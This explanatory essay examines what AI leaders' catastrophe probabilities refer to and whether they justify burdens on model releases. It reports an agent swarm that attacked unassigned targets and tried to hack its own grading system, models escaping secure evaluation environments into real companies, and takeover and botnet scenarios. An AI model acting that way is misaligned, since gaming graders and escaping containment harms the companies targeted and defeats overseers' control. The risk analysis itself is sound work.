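# What AI leaders' catastrophe probabilities refer to, and whether they can justify burdens on a model's release

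## What a quoted probability of catastrophe has to specify

Executives and senior researchers at AI companies have publicly estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a civilization-scale disaster. People in the field call this estimate a p(doom), or catastrophe probability. The best-known figures run from about 10 to 25 percent. Whether figures that high justify keeping an AI model off the market until its developer has shown it to be safe depends on what each speaker was estimating. The figures are often quoted publicly without that information.

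In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). He replied that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and the reply became the headline of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is a much narrower event than things going badly. It did not specify what period the 25 percent covered, whether Amodei was assuming that companies would take enough care, or whether he meant Anthropic's models or everyone's.

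To interpret a quoted probability of catastrophe, a reader needs to know the outcome (which event the figure is about), the condition (what the speaker assumes will happen first), the scope (whose AI it covers) and the horizon (the period it covers). If any of these changes, the speaker may honestly give a very different number without having changed their opinions.

### A degree of belief

The term p(doom) began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty. It spread widely in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter on the dangers of AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which tells this history, contrasts p(doom) with a figure from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Graunt's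 figure is an objective probability, a frequency in the world that anyone could check by repeating the count. A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident one person is, given what that person knows. Each person's probabilities must be consistent, so someone who gives catastrophe 25 percent must give its absence 75 percent, but two people with the same evidence can still give different probabilities.

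There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a probability, and there is no standard method for estimating one, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. People use their own judgment about how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to align with human intentions, and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has given an estimate himself, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such estimates is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

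A single percentage also doesn't show how much the speaker knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, and one has a star while the other two are blank. Based on those three, you would estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the other three faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the evidence only shows that the probability is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6.

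Lohn applies the same reasoning to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. One speaker might have no sense of ignorance, being 25 percent certain that catastrophe will come and 75 percent certain that it will not. Another, with almost nothing to go on, might be 0.1 percent certain that it will come, 0.3 percent certain that it will not, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6 percent. Both would say 25 percent, because the odds are one to three in each case.

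### Outcome

Lohn suspects that loose terms account for part of the disagreement among experts, and "doom" is an obvious candidate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, takes it to mean human extinction. Scribner found that some people use it that way, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) places Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction next to Amodei's 25 percent for things going "really, really badly", as if both figures were estimates of the same outcome. Even Lohn's brief describes one group's 25 percent first as the chance of an existential catastrophe and later as the chance of extinction by 2100.

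Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over civilization's long-term course and cannot realistically regain it. Disempowerment could happen gradually and without a disaster, as people hand over more and more decisions, and they might stay alive and even prosperous throughout. Extinction needs much more explanation, because people live all over the planet and some would adapt to almost anything. Anyone who predicts it has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

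"Existential catastrophe" is the usual umbrella term for these outcomes, but philosophers disagree about what it covers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and raises two problems with it. Humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can matter. And if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans and flourished, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still leaves out a dictatorship that uses advanced technology to control the whole world forever, or a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence.

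The definition Greaves prefers covers all of these. It counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the event permanently wipes out a large fraction of humanity's expected value, meaning the average worth of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Leaving aside the requirement of permanence, an event C qualifies if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future and p stands for the probabilities that the present evidence supports. p_C is what those probabilities become supposing C happens, and p_X is what they become supposing humanity dies out at once and painlessly. The left side is the loss from C, the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of the extinction loss that counts as large. Greaves allows that α might be 90 percent or 50 percent. An event that causes 60 percent of the loss from extinction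 is therefore an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent, but not if α is 90 percent. A global dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown still qualifies, because the loss does not have to be certain.

Two other definitions are in wide use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition includes both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord's definition, in his book *The Precipice*, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves argues that "potential", on its best reading, is equivalent to expected value.

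Extinction and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. A future in which people live comfortably with no say in what happens to them could count as an existential catastrophe, but a figure for "AI kills everyone" leaves it out. A war or an economic breakdown that ruins two decades before people recover belongs in neither category, though it surely belongs under "really, really badly". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker gives 4 percent to extinction, another 8 percent to a permanent loss of control that leaves survivors, and another 13 percent to a terrible period that ends. That speaker's p(doom) is 4, 12 or 25 percent, depending on what "doom" means.

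A probability of catastrophe may be ambiguous even when it names the outcome. Ord defined his terms with care and put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five scenarios this estimate might include, among them an AI that seizes power, an AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner, and an AI that upsets the nuclear balance as a side effect of its ordinary work. It is unclear which of these the 1 in 10 covers. If it covers only some, the total risk from AI could be higher.

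### Condition

Some speakers give an all-in estimate, a probability that already allows for the safety work and regulation they expect. Others give a conditional estimate, which holds only if a stated assumption is true. If A stands for adequate safety effort and C for catastrophe, the two kinds fit together like this:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

A speaker might think that adequate effort is 60 percent likely, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent with it and 55 percent without it. The speaker's overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.25. The speaker could truthfully give 5 percent to one audience, 55 percent to another and 25 percent to a third, and headlines quoting these figures would seem to report the views of three different people.

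A second speaker might accept both conditional figures but have more faith in governments and companies, and put the chance of adequate safety effort at 90 percent. That speaker's all-in figure would be 10 percent. The two speakers agree about how dangerous the technology is and disagree only about how likely adequate effort is. A legislator considering regulation who took the first speaker's 25 percent as the risk without adequate effort would understate it by more than half, because the first speaker puts that risk at 55 percent. The all-in figure also hides how much adequate effort reduces the risk, which is 50 percentage points for both speakers.

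Besides conditions about safety effort, many estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If a speaker thinks that has an even chance of happening within the period and sees no danger otherwise, "25 percent if we get superintelligence" becomes 12.5 percent overall. Several conditions in a row can shrink the total very fast. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability into four components. One of their illustrative scenarios sets one component at 50 percent and the other three at 1 percent each, for a total of 0.01 percent. They knew of no expert who had given estimates for the components.

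The same split helps interpret changes in a speaker's figure over time. Looking back on his book, Ord says that people lowered the danger from climate change by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive than scientists had feared showed that the danger had been smaller all along. A p(doom) might likewise fall because adequate safety effort has become more likely, or because the speaker has learned something about the technology and would now lower the 55 percent as well.

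### Scope

When people ask the head of an AI company for a probability of catastrophe, they are normally asking about AI as a whole, including the work of every other developer and of companies not yet founded. Listeners may well hear the answer as a statement about that company's products. A chief executive can consistently believe that AI carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and that the company's next model carries almost none. Whether anyone could divide the larger figure among individual releases is a separate problem.

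Some catastrophes would have no single model as their cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that harmful use by people, failures inside organizations and competitive pressure to deploy can each lead to disaster, and that a scenario about a single rogue AI does not cover them all. If essential institutions come to rely on the same few systems, those institutions may fail at the same time. If people lose control gradually, through years of growing dependence, it may be impossible to identify one release as the cause.

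### Horizon

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years and a 10 percent chance over a hundred are very different claims. The simplest way to compare them is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of catastrophe within n years is p = 1 − (1 − r)^n. Solving for r gives r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

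| Period over which the chance is 10 percent | Constant yearly risk | Chance over a century at that yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.6% | 93% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 65% |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 30% |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 10% |

A probability's time horizon is easily lost when others repeat the estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) keeps the decade in its full headline, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no period in its headline. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, about four years away. By the arithmetic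 above, that error more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

The arithmetic itself is somewhat suspect, however. A constant yearly risk suits asteroids, which are as likely to arrive in one year as in the next. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk, which comes with being in a certain situation and accumulates while it lasts. A step risk comes with moving from one situation to another, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The distinction appears to be Bostrom's, and the entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

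If that is right, the danger is concentrated around the arrival of one technology. A person who expects superintelligence within ten years, and thinks the world will be fairly safe after the transition, could say 10 percent for the decade and 11 percent for the century. The table would give 65 percent for the century. Someone who expects the same technology in 2070 might say almost zero for the decade and 10 percent for the century. A constant risk of 1.05 percent a year would also leave humanity with about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting five hundred years, and few people who quote 10 percent for a decade can mean that. The true risk may be a mixture of the two kinds, since misuse looks more like a state risk. The opportunity for it lasts as long as people who would abuse dangerous systems can get them. So the conversion can show that two figures are not comparable, but it is a poor guide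 to what a speaker would have said about another period.

### Burdens on release

A premarket burden is a requirement that a developer must meet before releasing a model. It might be outside testing, a proof of safety, or government approval. It takes up the developer's time and money even if the model turns out to be harmless, so it needs a justification in advance.

A class-wide rule places such a burden on every model that meets a general test, without requiring a finding about any particular model. Such rules typically target frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the amount of computing power used to train them. Most of the models a rule will govern do not exist when lawmakers write it.

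A release-specific finding is a judgment about whether releasing a particular model is acceptably safe, based on evidence about that model. The evidence might come from tests of how much the model helps a novice make a weapon, or of how it behaves when working unsupervised.

One law can involve both a class-wide rule and release-specific findings. If a statute says that every frontier model must pass outside testing, the requirement is the rule and each pass or fail is a finding. Many countries regulate medicines this way. The law requires approval for every new drug, and the regulator judges each drug on its own trials. Someone defending the statute can argue from the dangers of the technology as a whole, but someone deciding on a single model also needs to know its marginal risk, which is the risk that this release adds to what would exist without it, given what rivals have released or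 will release.

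## Dario Amodei's 25 percent

Amodei's 25 percent is the highest of the best-known figures, and it began as the upper end of a range. He has discussed it publicly at least four times since 2023, and the event it refers to has changed slightly each time.

### The questions and the answers

On July 10, 2023, at a Fortune conference in Utah, someone asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He said he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", and thought it "incumbent on us" to act (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). At the same event he described short-, medium- and long-term worries (Fortune, 2023). The short-term worry was bias and misinformation. The medium-term worry, a couple of years away, was people doing "very bad things" with models that had become good at science and engineering. The long-term worry was models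 that act on their own and become hard to stop, with existential risk at the extreme end. "This will go wrong" could refer to the long-term worry alone, to both the medium- and long-term worries, or to AI in general.

Amodei gave the range of 10 to 25 percent three months later on a technology podcast, in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, released on October 6, 2023. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* quoted him later that month on the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This is his most exact description of the outcome the number refers to. It sets a minimum size for the disaster but leaves open its kind and whether civilization recovers. The episode's chapter list has "Will AI destroy humanity?" about forty minutes before "Probability of AI Catastrophe", so the show apparently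 treated extinction and catastrophe as separate subjects.

The 25 percent figure became famous at the Axios summit in Washington on September 17, 2025, when Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). Axios reported that Amodei replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He may have moved from his earlier range to its upper end because he had become more worried. It is equally possible that VandeHei wanted one number and Amodei picked the cautious end.

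Axios also worded the question more broadly in a social media post from the summit, which Windows Central reproduced. In the post, VandeHei asks for the probability that AI "ends in disaster", which covers much more than the destruction of humanity in the article's definition of p(doom).

The number came up again in 2026, when the journalist Emily Chang interviewed Amodei for Bloomberg's series The Circuit. A photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the interview to April 30, and Bloomberg released the resulting documentary, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), on June 10. Chang said he had given "roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse" and asked whether something Anthropic built could be the cause. In the transcript, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replies "I certainly hope not" and explains where "that probability" comes from, without correcting or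 repeating the range. A moment later he agrees that "25% is too high".

According to the published summary of a longer cut, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei "reaffirmed" a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational collapse. The summary is fair insofar as he treated the number as his own, but in the documentary the phrase "civilizational collapse" is Chang's. Amodei's own phrase from 2023 was broader, because something can go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization without civilization collapsing.

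### What going badly includes

None of these answers is about extinction alone, but some outlets wrote as if the 2025 answer were. Windows Central called it a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster", though it also counted badly misused AI among the things he meant. In September 2026 Axios put his 25 percent beside estimates of extinction. On the same day it published an article in which Scribner gave 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome", a phrase much closer to what Amodei had said.

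*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026, is the best guide to what he fears. He starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about them the way a major state's national security adviser would.

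Amodei lists five worries. The AI might have hostile aims of its own. It might obey its users, and so help terrorists cause far more destruction than they could alone. A dictator or a rogue company might use it to dominate the world. It might take part peacefully in the economy and still cause mass unemployment or a radical concentration of wealth. Finally, the speed of change might destabilize societies in ways that are hard to foresee.

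If all five count as things going "really, really badly", that outcome includes much more than extinction, and more than existential catastrophe too, since mass unemployment might eventually end. But Amodei did not offer the list as a breakdown of his 25 percent, so it is only indirect evidence of what he meant on stage four months earlier.

The 25 percent surely includes extinction. Under the first worry, Amodei describes several reasons a model might try to wipe out humanity. It might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. But his probability of extinction would equal 25 percent only if he thought that every bad future ended without survivors, which is hard to believe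 because two of the essay's five categories are economic disruption and indirect effects.

The essay also helps explain why Amodei's figure is not higher. He disputes the argument that powerful AI will almost inevitably seek power. According to that argument, gaining power helps with nearly all of the many tasks a model is trained on, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from humans. Amodei replies that this treats a vague story about incentives as a proof, and that in his experience it is very hard to predict from first principles how a model will generalize. He adds that the argument assumes a model with a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically complicated, with many humanlike motivations picked up from human writing.

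Amodei accepts a weaker version of the argument. Models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, and some of those behaviors will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, the destructive ones could threaten more people, and perhaps eventually everyone. He therefore considers misalignment a real risk, but not an inevitable "or even probable" one. That view is consistent with a probability well above zero and well below one half, but the reasoning doesn't produce 25 percent in particular.

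The two probabilities in the 2025 answer add up to 100 percent, so they leave no room for a mixed future or for one in which AI turns out to be less important than Amodei expects. Yet in the January essay he allows that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, in which case many of his concerns would be moot. He may have been rounding. He may also have been assuming that powerful AI arrives, since things going "really, really well" in his sense, with most major diseases cured, depends on it. If so, the 25 percent is conditional on powerful AI arriving. That would make little difference for Amodei, who thinks there is a very strong chance of powerful AI within a few years, but a reader who doubts this would have to reduce the figure much more than he would.

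### Whether the figure allows for safety work

The other possible condition is inadequate safety effort. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the January essay as a warning of civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". If the 25 percent were conditional on a lack of such intervention, Amodei's overall estimate would be lower.

The essay only partly supports this reading. Amodei writes that if people act "decisively and carefully", they can overcome the risks, and that "our odds are good". This claim is about what happens with adequate effort, and it doesn't imply that disaster is certain, or has a 25 percent chance, without it. He also says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", so it is not well suited to explaining what his 25 percent means.

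*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) seems at first to go further and reject such probabilities altogether. Amodei recalls that when he was deciding whether to work in AI, some people imagined that building it was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the risk depended on choices such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, what safeguards they add against misuse, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but that the right choices can make it "very small".

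In this passage, Amodei rejects a *fixed* probability. A doctor can tell a smoker, without contradiction, that the chance of serious illness is 25 percent and that quitting will lower it. Amodei says he reached this view early in his career, before Anthropic existed. If his memory is right, he already held it when he gave his figures in 2023 and 2025, so the November essay does not withdraw them. His July 2023 answer fits this account, since he followed the number immediately with a call to act.

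Amodei's answers make much more sense as an all-in forecast, one that covers all the futures he considers likely, including those in which people respond sensibly. Each time he gave a number, the words that outlets quoted contained no "if". The stronger evidence is that he gave the remaining 75 percent to things going very well, which would be strangely optimistic if he were assuming that companies and governments would neglect safety.

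But Amodei also told Chang in the interview that half of what Anthropic does is try to reduce the risk, and that the company wants to make the probability "much, much lower". If he expected that work to succeed, an all-in figure should already have been lower. He may have meant that he hopes to do better than he expects, or he may have been giving the chance of disaster if things continue roughly as they are. The second meaning falls somewhere between the two readings and is probably how many people answer the question.

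The difference matters when the figure is combined with the claim in the November essay. Suppose that "very small" means 2 percent, and simplify by assuming that people either make the right choices or fail to. The formula for an all-in estimate then gives the chance of failure that a 25 percent forecast implies:

25% = (1 − q) × 2% + q × r

Here q is the chance that people fail to make the right choices, and r is the risk of catastrophe if they do fail.

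| Risk of catastrophe if people fail to make the right choices (r) | Implied chance that they fail (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 30% | 82% |

On the all-in reading, Amodei would have to think that people have nearly a one in four chance of failing, even if failure made catastrophe certain. In every row, more than 23 of the 25 percentage points come from the futures in which they fail, so his figure is largely a judgment about how companies and governments will behave. On the conditional reading, r is 25 percent. If failure were as likely as not, his overall estimate would be 13.5 percent. The 2 percent risk of catastrophe if people don't fail is invented, but any value that could reasonably be called "very small" gives similar results.

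Amodei's September 2026 case for slowing down also depends on the idea that the risk can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he became convinced that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The first is that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

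The second reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had assigned and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the system grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

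Slowing down helps only if developers can use the time well. Amodei thinks they could not have done so if they had paused AI in 2023, as some proposed, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in informative ways, so he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

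The argument is plausible, but it depends on his judgment that alignment researchers would make good use of the time, and he doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall. He also thinks that going too slowly would delay treatments for disease and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he still opposes stopping or pausing development. But in November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

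Amodei's argument for slowing down starts from the recent acceleration and from what particular systems did, and it doesn't need the 25 percent. This is consistent with what he wrote in January, when his p(doom) was already well known. He rejected the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. He favored limited rules, and thought that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that address it. By the time of the Bloomberg documentary, he wanted mandatory testing of models before release, citing what Anthropic had seen with Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. In November he outlined legislation for frontier models. People who cite Amodei's 25 percent to call for heavier regulation are making an argument that he has largely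 avoided.

### Whose AI, and by when

Chang has come closer than anyone else to asking Amodei whether his figure is about Anthropic. Amodei attributed the probability to the technology itself, to "the existence of many countries in the world", and to the existence of many companies, with new ones appearing if an existing one leaves a gap. His figure therefore covers all of AI, which implies that it would not fall to zero if Anthropic closed.

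He then compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still can't guarantee that its planes will never crash. Chang replied that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. Amodei agreed and called the figure too high, but he was not accepting it as the risk from Anthropic's products. His 25 percent referred to the whole industry, and Chang had applied it to a single plane. "Ten times safer" was also part of the comparison, not a measurement of Anthropic's share of the risk.

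The airline comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a traveler can choose a safer airline or stay home, but no one can avoid a civilization-scale disaster by choosing a safer AI company. One safe company protects people from such a disaster only if it makes the others safer or replaces them.

Amodei claims that Anthropic makes other AI companies safer. According to the summary of the longer interview, he argues that Anthropic's actions lower the probability of collapse more than they raise it. In the November essay, he describes the supposed mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few conversations. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and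 that being in the lead also accelerates the field. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether the net effect is positive, and Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that it is. His claim is also about the company's influence over many years, so it is little help in estimating how much any one model adds to the risk.

The 25 percent figure has no stated time horizon in any of the four exchanges. If the yearly risk is constant, the figure could mean about 5.6 percent a year over five years or about 0.3 percent a year over a century.

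However, he probably doesn't think the risk is the same every year. In January he described humanity as entering a "rite of passage", and in November he wrote of the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Both phrases suggest a step risk, with the danger concentrated in the period when powerful AI arrives. In January he thought this could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off. The most natural guess is that his 25 percent covers the transition, however long it takes, and that he expects most of the danger to fall within the next decade or so. Because this is a guess, it would be inaccurate to report "25 percent within ten years" as his estimate.

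Amodei gives a more precise time frame for the botnet, 6 to 12 months, but it can't be applied to his 25 percent estimate, which has no date. He describes what a swarm might become capable of in that time without giving a probability that it would happen, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is far short of a civilization-scale disaster. The 25 percent also doesn't account for the acceleration or the OpenAI incident that changed his mind about the pace of development, because he spoke to Chang in April 2026, before either happened.

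## Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent"

Amodei gave no date for his 25 percent and described the outcome only loosely. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment science), specified both. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The estimate made headlines by the next morning, and many people who repeated it changed what it referred to.

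### Three posts

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was leaving the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

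Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted the most widely repeated part of Coxon's thread, in which he said AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, executives' public figures may be lower than the ones they believe, though nobody outside those private conversations can check.

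Hubinger replied that night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we" still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and were "not clearly on track" to get one.

In a follow-up post, which McGreevy quoted in full, Hubinger cited Anthropic's latest Risk Report and wrote, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He wrote that this was "happening faster than we thought".

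Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models, then posted his own thread. He was writing in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this "could happen in the next few years". He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

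| | Outcome | Probability | Period | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | None given | By the end of the decade | People building AI |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | Within the next decade | His own |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | None given | The next few years | AI developers |

Only Hubinger gave a probability. Coxon and Marks reported that other people think AI "could" cause extinction, which even someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could agree with. It is also unclear how much of what Coxon said Hubinger was endorsing when he called him correct. Hubinger repeated Coxon's claim about what developers believe but gave a longer period, and his phrase "trying its best" is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

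### What the 10 percent covers

Hubinger's figure covers only human extinction, so it excludes a future in which AI destroyed every government but a few thousand people survived. Because extinction is only one of the ways AI could go badly, he must think the chance of things going "really, really badly", in Amodei's phrase, is at least as high as his own figure and probably a good deal higher. For example, someone who gives extinction a 12 percent chance and thinks half of all very bad futures end in extinction would give a very bad future a 24 percent chance. Hubinger may therefore well be more pessimistic than Amodei, even though his figure is lower.

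Hubinger didn't explain how AI would kill everyone, as the BBC pointed out in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). That is a serious omission in a prediction of extinction.

"Within the next decade", written in September 2026, means by about September 2036. "More than" makes the 10 percent a minimum. Someone who believed 60 percent could have written the same sentence, but would probably have given the higher number, so Hubinger most likely meant a number not very far above 10 percent.

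Hubinger attached no condition to the estimate. He mentioned the missing plan for aligning superintelligence as a fact about the present, and his number presumably allows for the chance that somebody will find one in time. It is best read as an all-in estimate. It must also allow for the chance that superintelligence never arrives, because his follow-up makes superintelligence the source of the danger. If s is the chance that it arrives by 2036 and x is the chance that it then kills everyone within the period, and if the risk from all other AI is close to zero, then

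s × x > 10%

| Chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 (s) | Chance that it then kills everyone (x) |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 11% |
| 50% | More than 20% |
| 25% | More than 40% |

Hubinger did not give either number, but the less likely he thinks superintelligence is, the more lethal he must think it would be. This distinction also helps explain why other researchers disagree with him so strongly. The Next Web reported that some put the risk at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading toward the jump in capability he describes. They disagree with him about how likely superintelligence is, but they might agree about how lethal it would be.

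Hubinger wrote about "AI" without naming a developer, so the figure covers systems that anyone might build, including Anthropic's competitors. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but he introduced the number with "I personally". The Next Web accordingly described it as a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

### The risk from present models

Hubinger's follow-up is consistent with his first post because the two discuss different systems. His estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 covers everything that developers build over those ten years. In the follow-up, "low" describes the risk from only the models that existed in September 2026. To use invented numbers, a person could agree with both posts while putting the risk of extinction at 0.01 percent from present models, 0.5 percent from their successors over the next two years, and 11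 percent from later superintelligent systems.

To convey how alarming Hubinger sounded to people outside the industry, Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers in this story are on a present-generation aircraft, so the warning gives them no reason to get off, though it does give them an excellent reason to ask what Boeing is building next.

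This is a problem for anyone who cites the 10 percent as a reason to block a current model, because Hubinger, an expert on the question, thinks current models pose little risk. An advocate could answer that he is right about superintelligence and wrong about current models, but would then need separate evidence, because the 10 percent doesn't support that claim.

Marks did offer some evidence about present models. He wrote that models from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies", although nobody had asked them to. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The break-ins are a good reason to doubt that developers control what they build, and that doubt matters more as models become more capable. But they don't show that these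 models could have killed everyone, so Marks's evidence is compatible with Hubinger's "low".

A more careful argument would connect the 10 percent to a current model through the model's use in AI research. If AI becomes dangerous by helping to build its own successors, a harmless model can still bring a dangerous one closer, and Hubinger thinks this process has already begun. But a company can use a model for AI research without releasing it. The argument therefore supports limits on how companies use AI to develop AI, or what Coxon called "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", better than it supports a test before release. Someone making the argument would also have to estimate how much one model speeds up AI development, and Hubinger did not.

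Hubinger's "low" is not a number, and a chance of extinction that sounds low might still be unacceptable. He cited Anthropic's own report, so he may have meant only Anthropic's models. By August, Anthropic had also become "less confident" in some of its low ratings, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. The word "present" also goes out of date quickly, and Hubinger's reassurance does not extend to models that were still in training. On the day of Coxon's resignation, Nolan reported, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

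### How the claim changed as it spread

Reporters most often got the time horizon wrong. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which is about 2030, and Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which is about 2036. The two phrases are easy to confuse. An Axios article quoted all three researchers exactly, but opened by saying they had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's horizon but is about six years earlier than Hubinger's.

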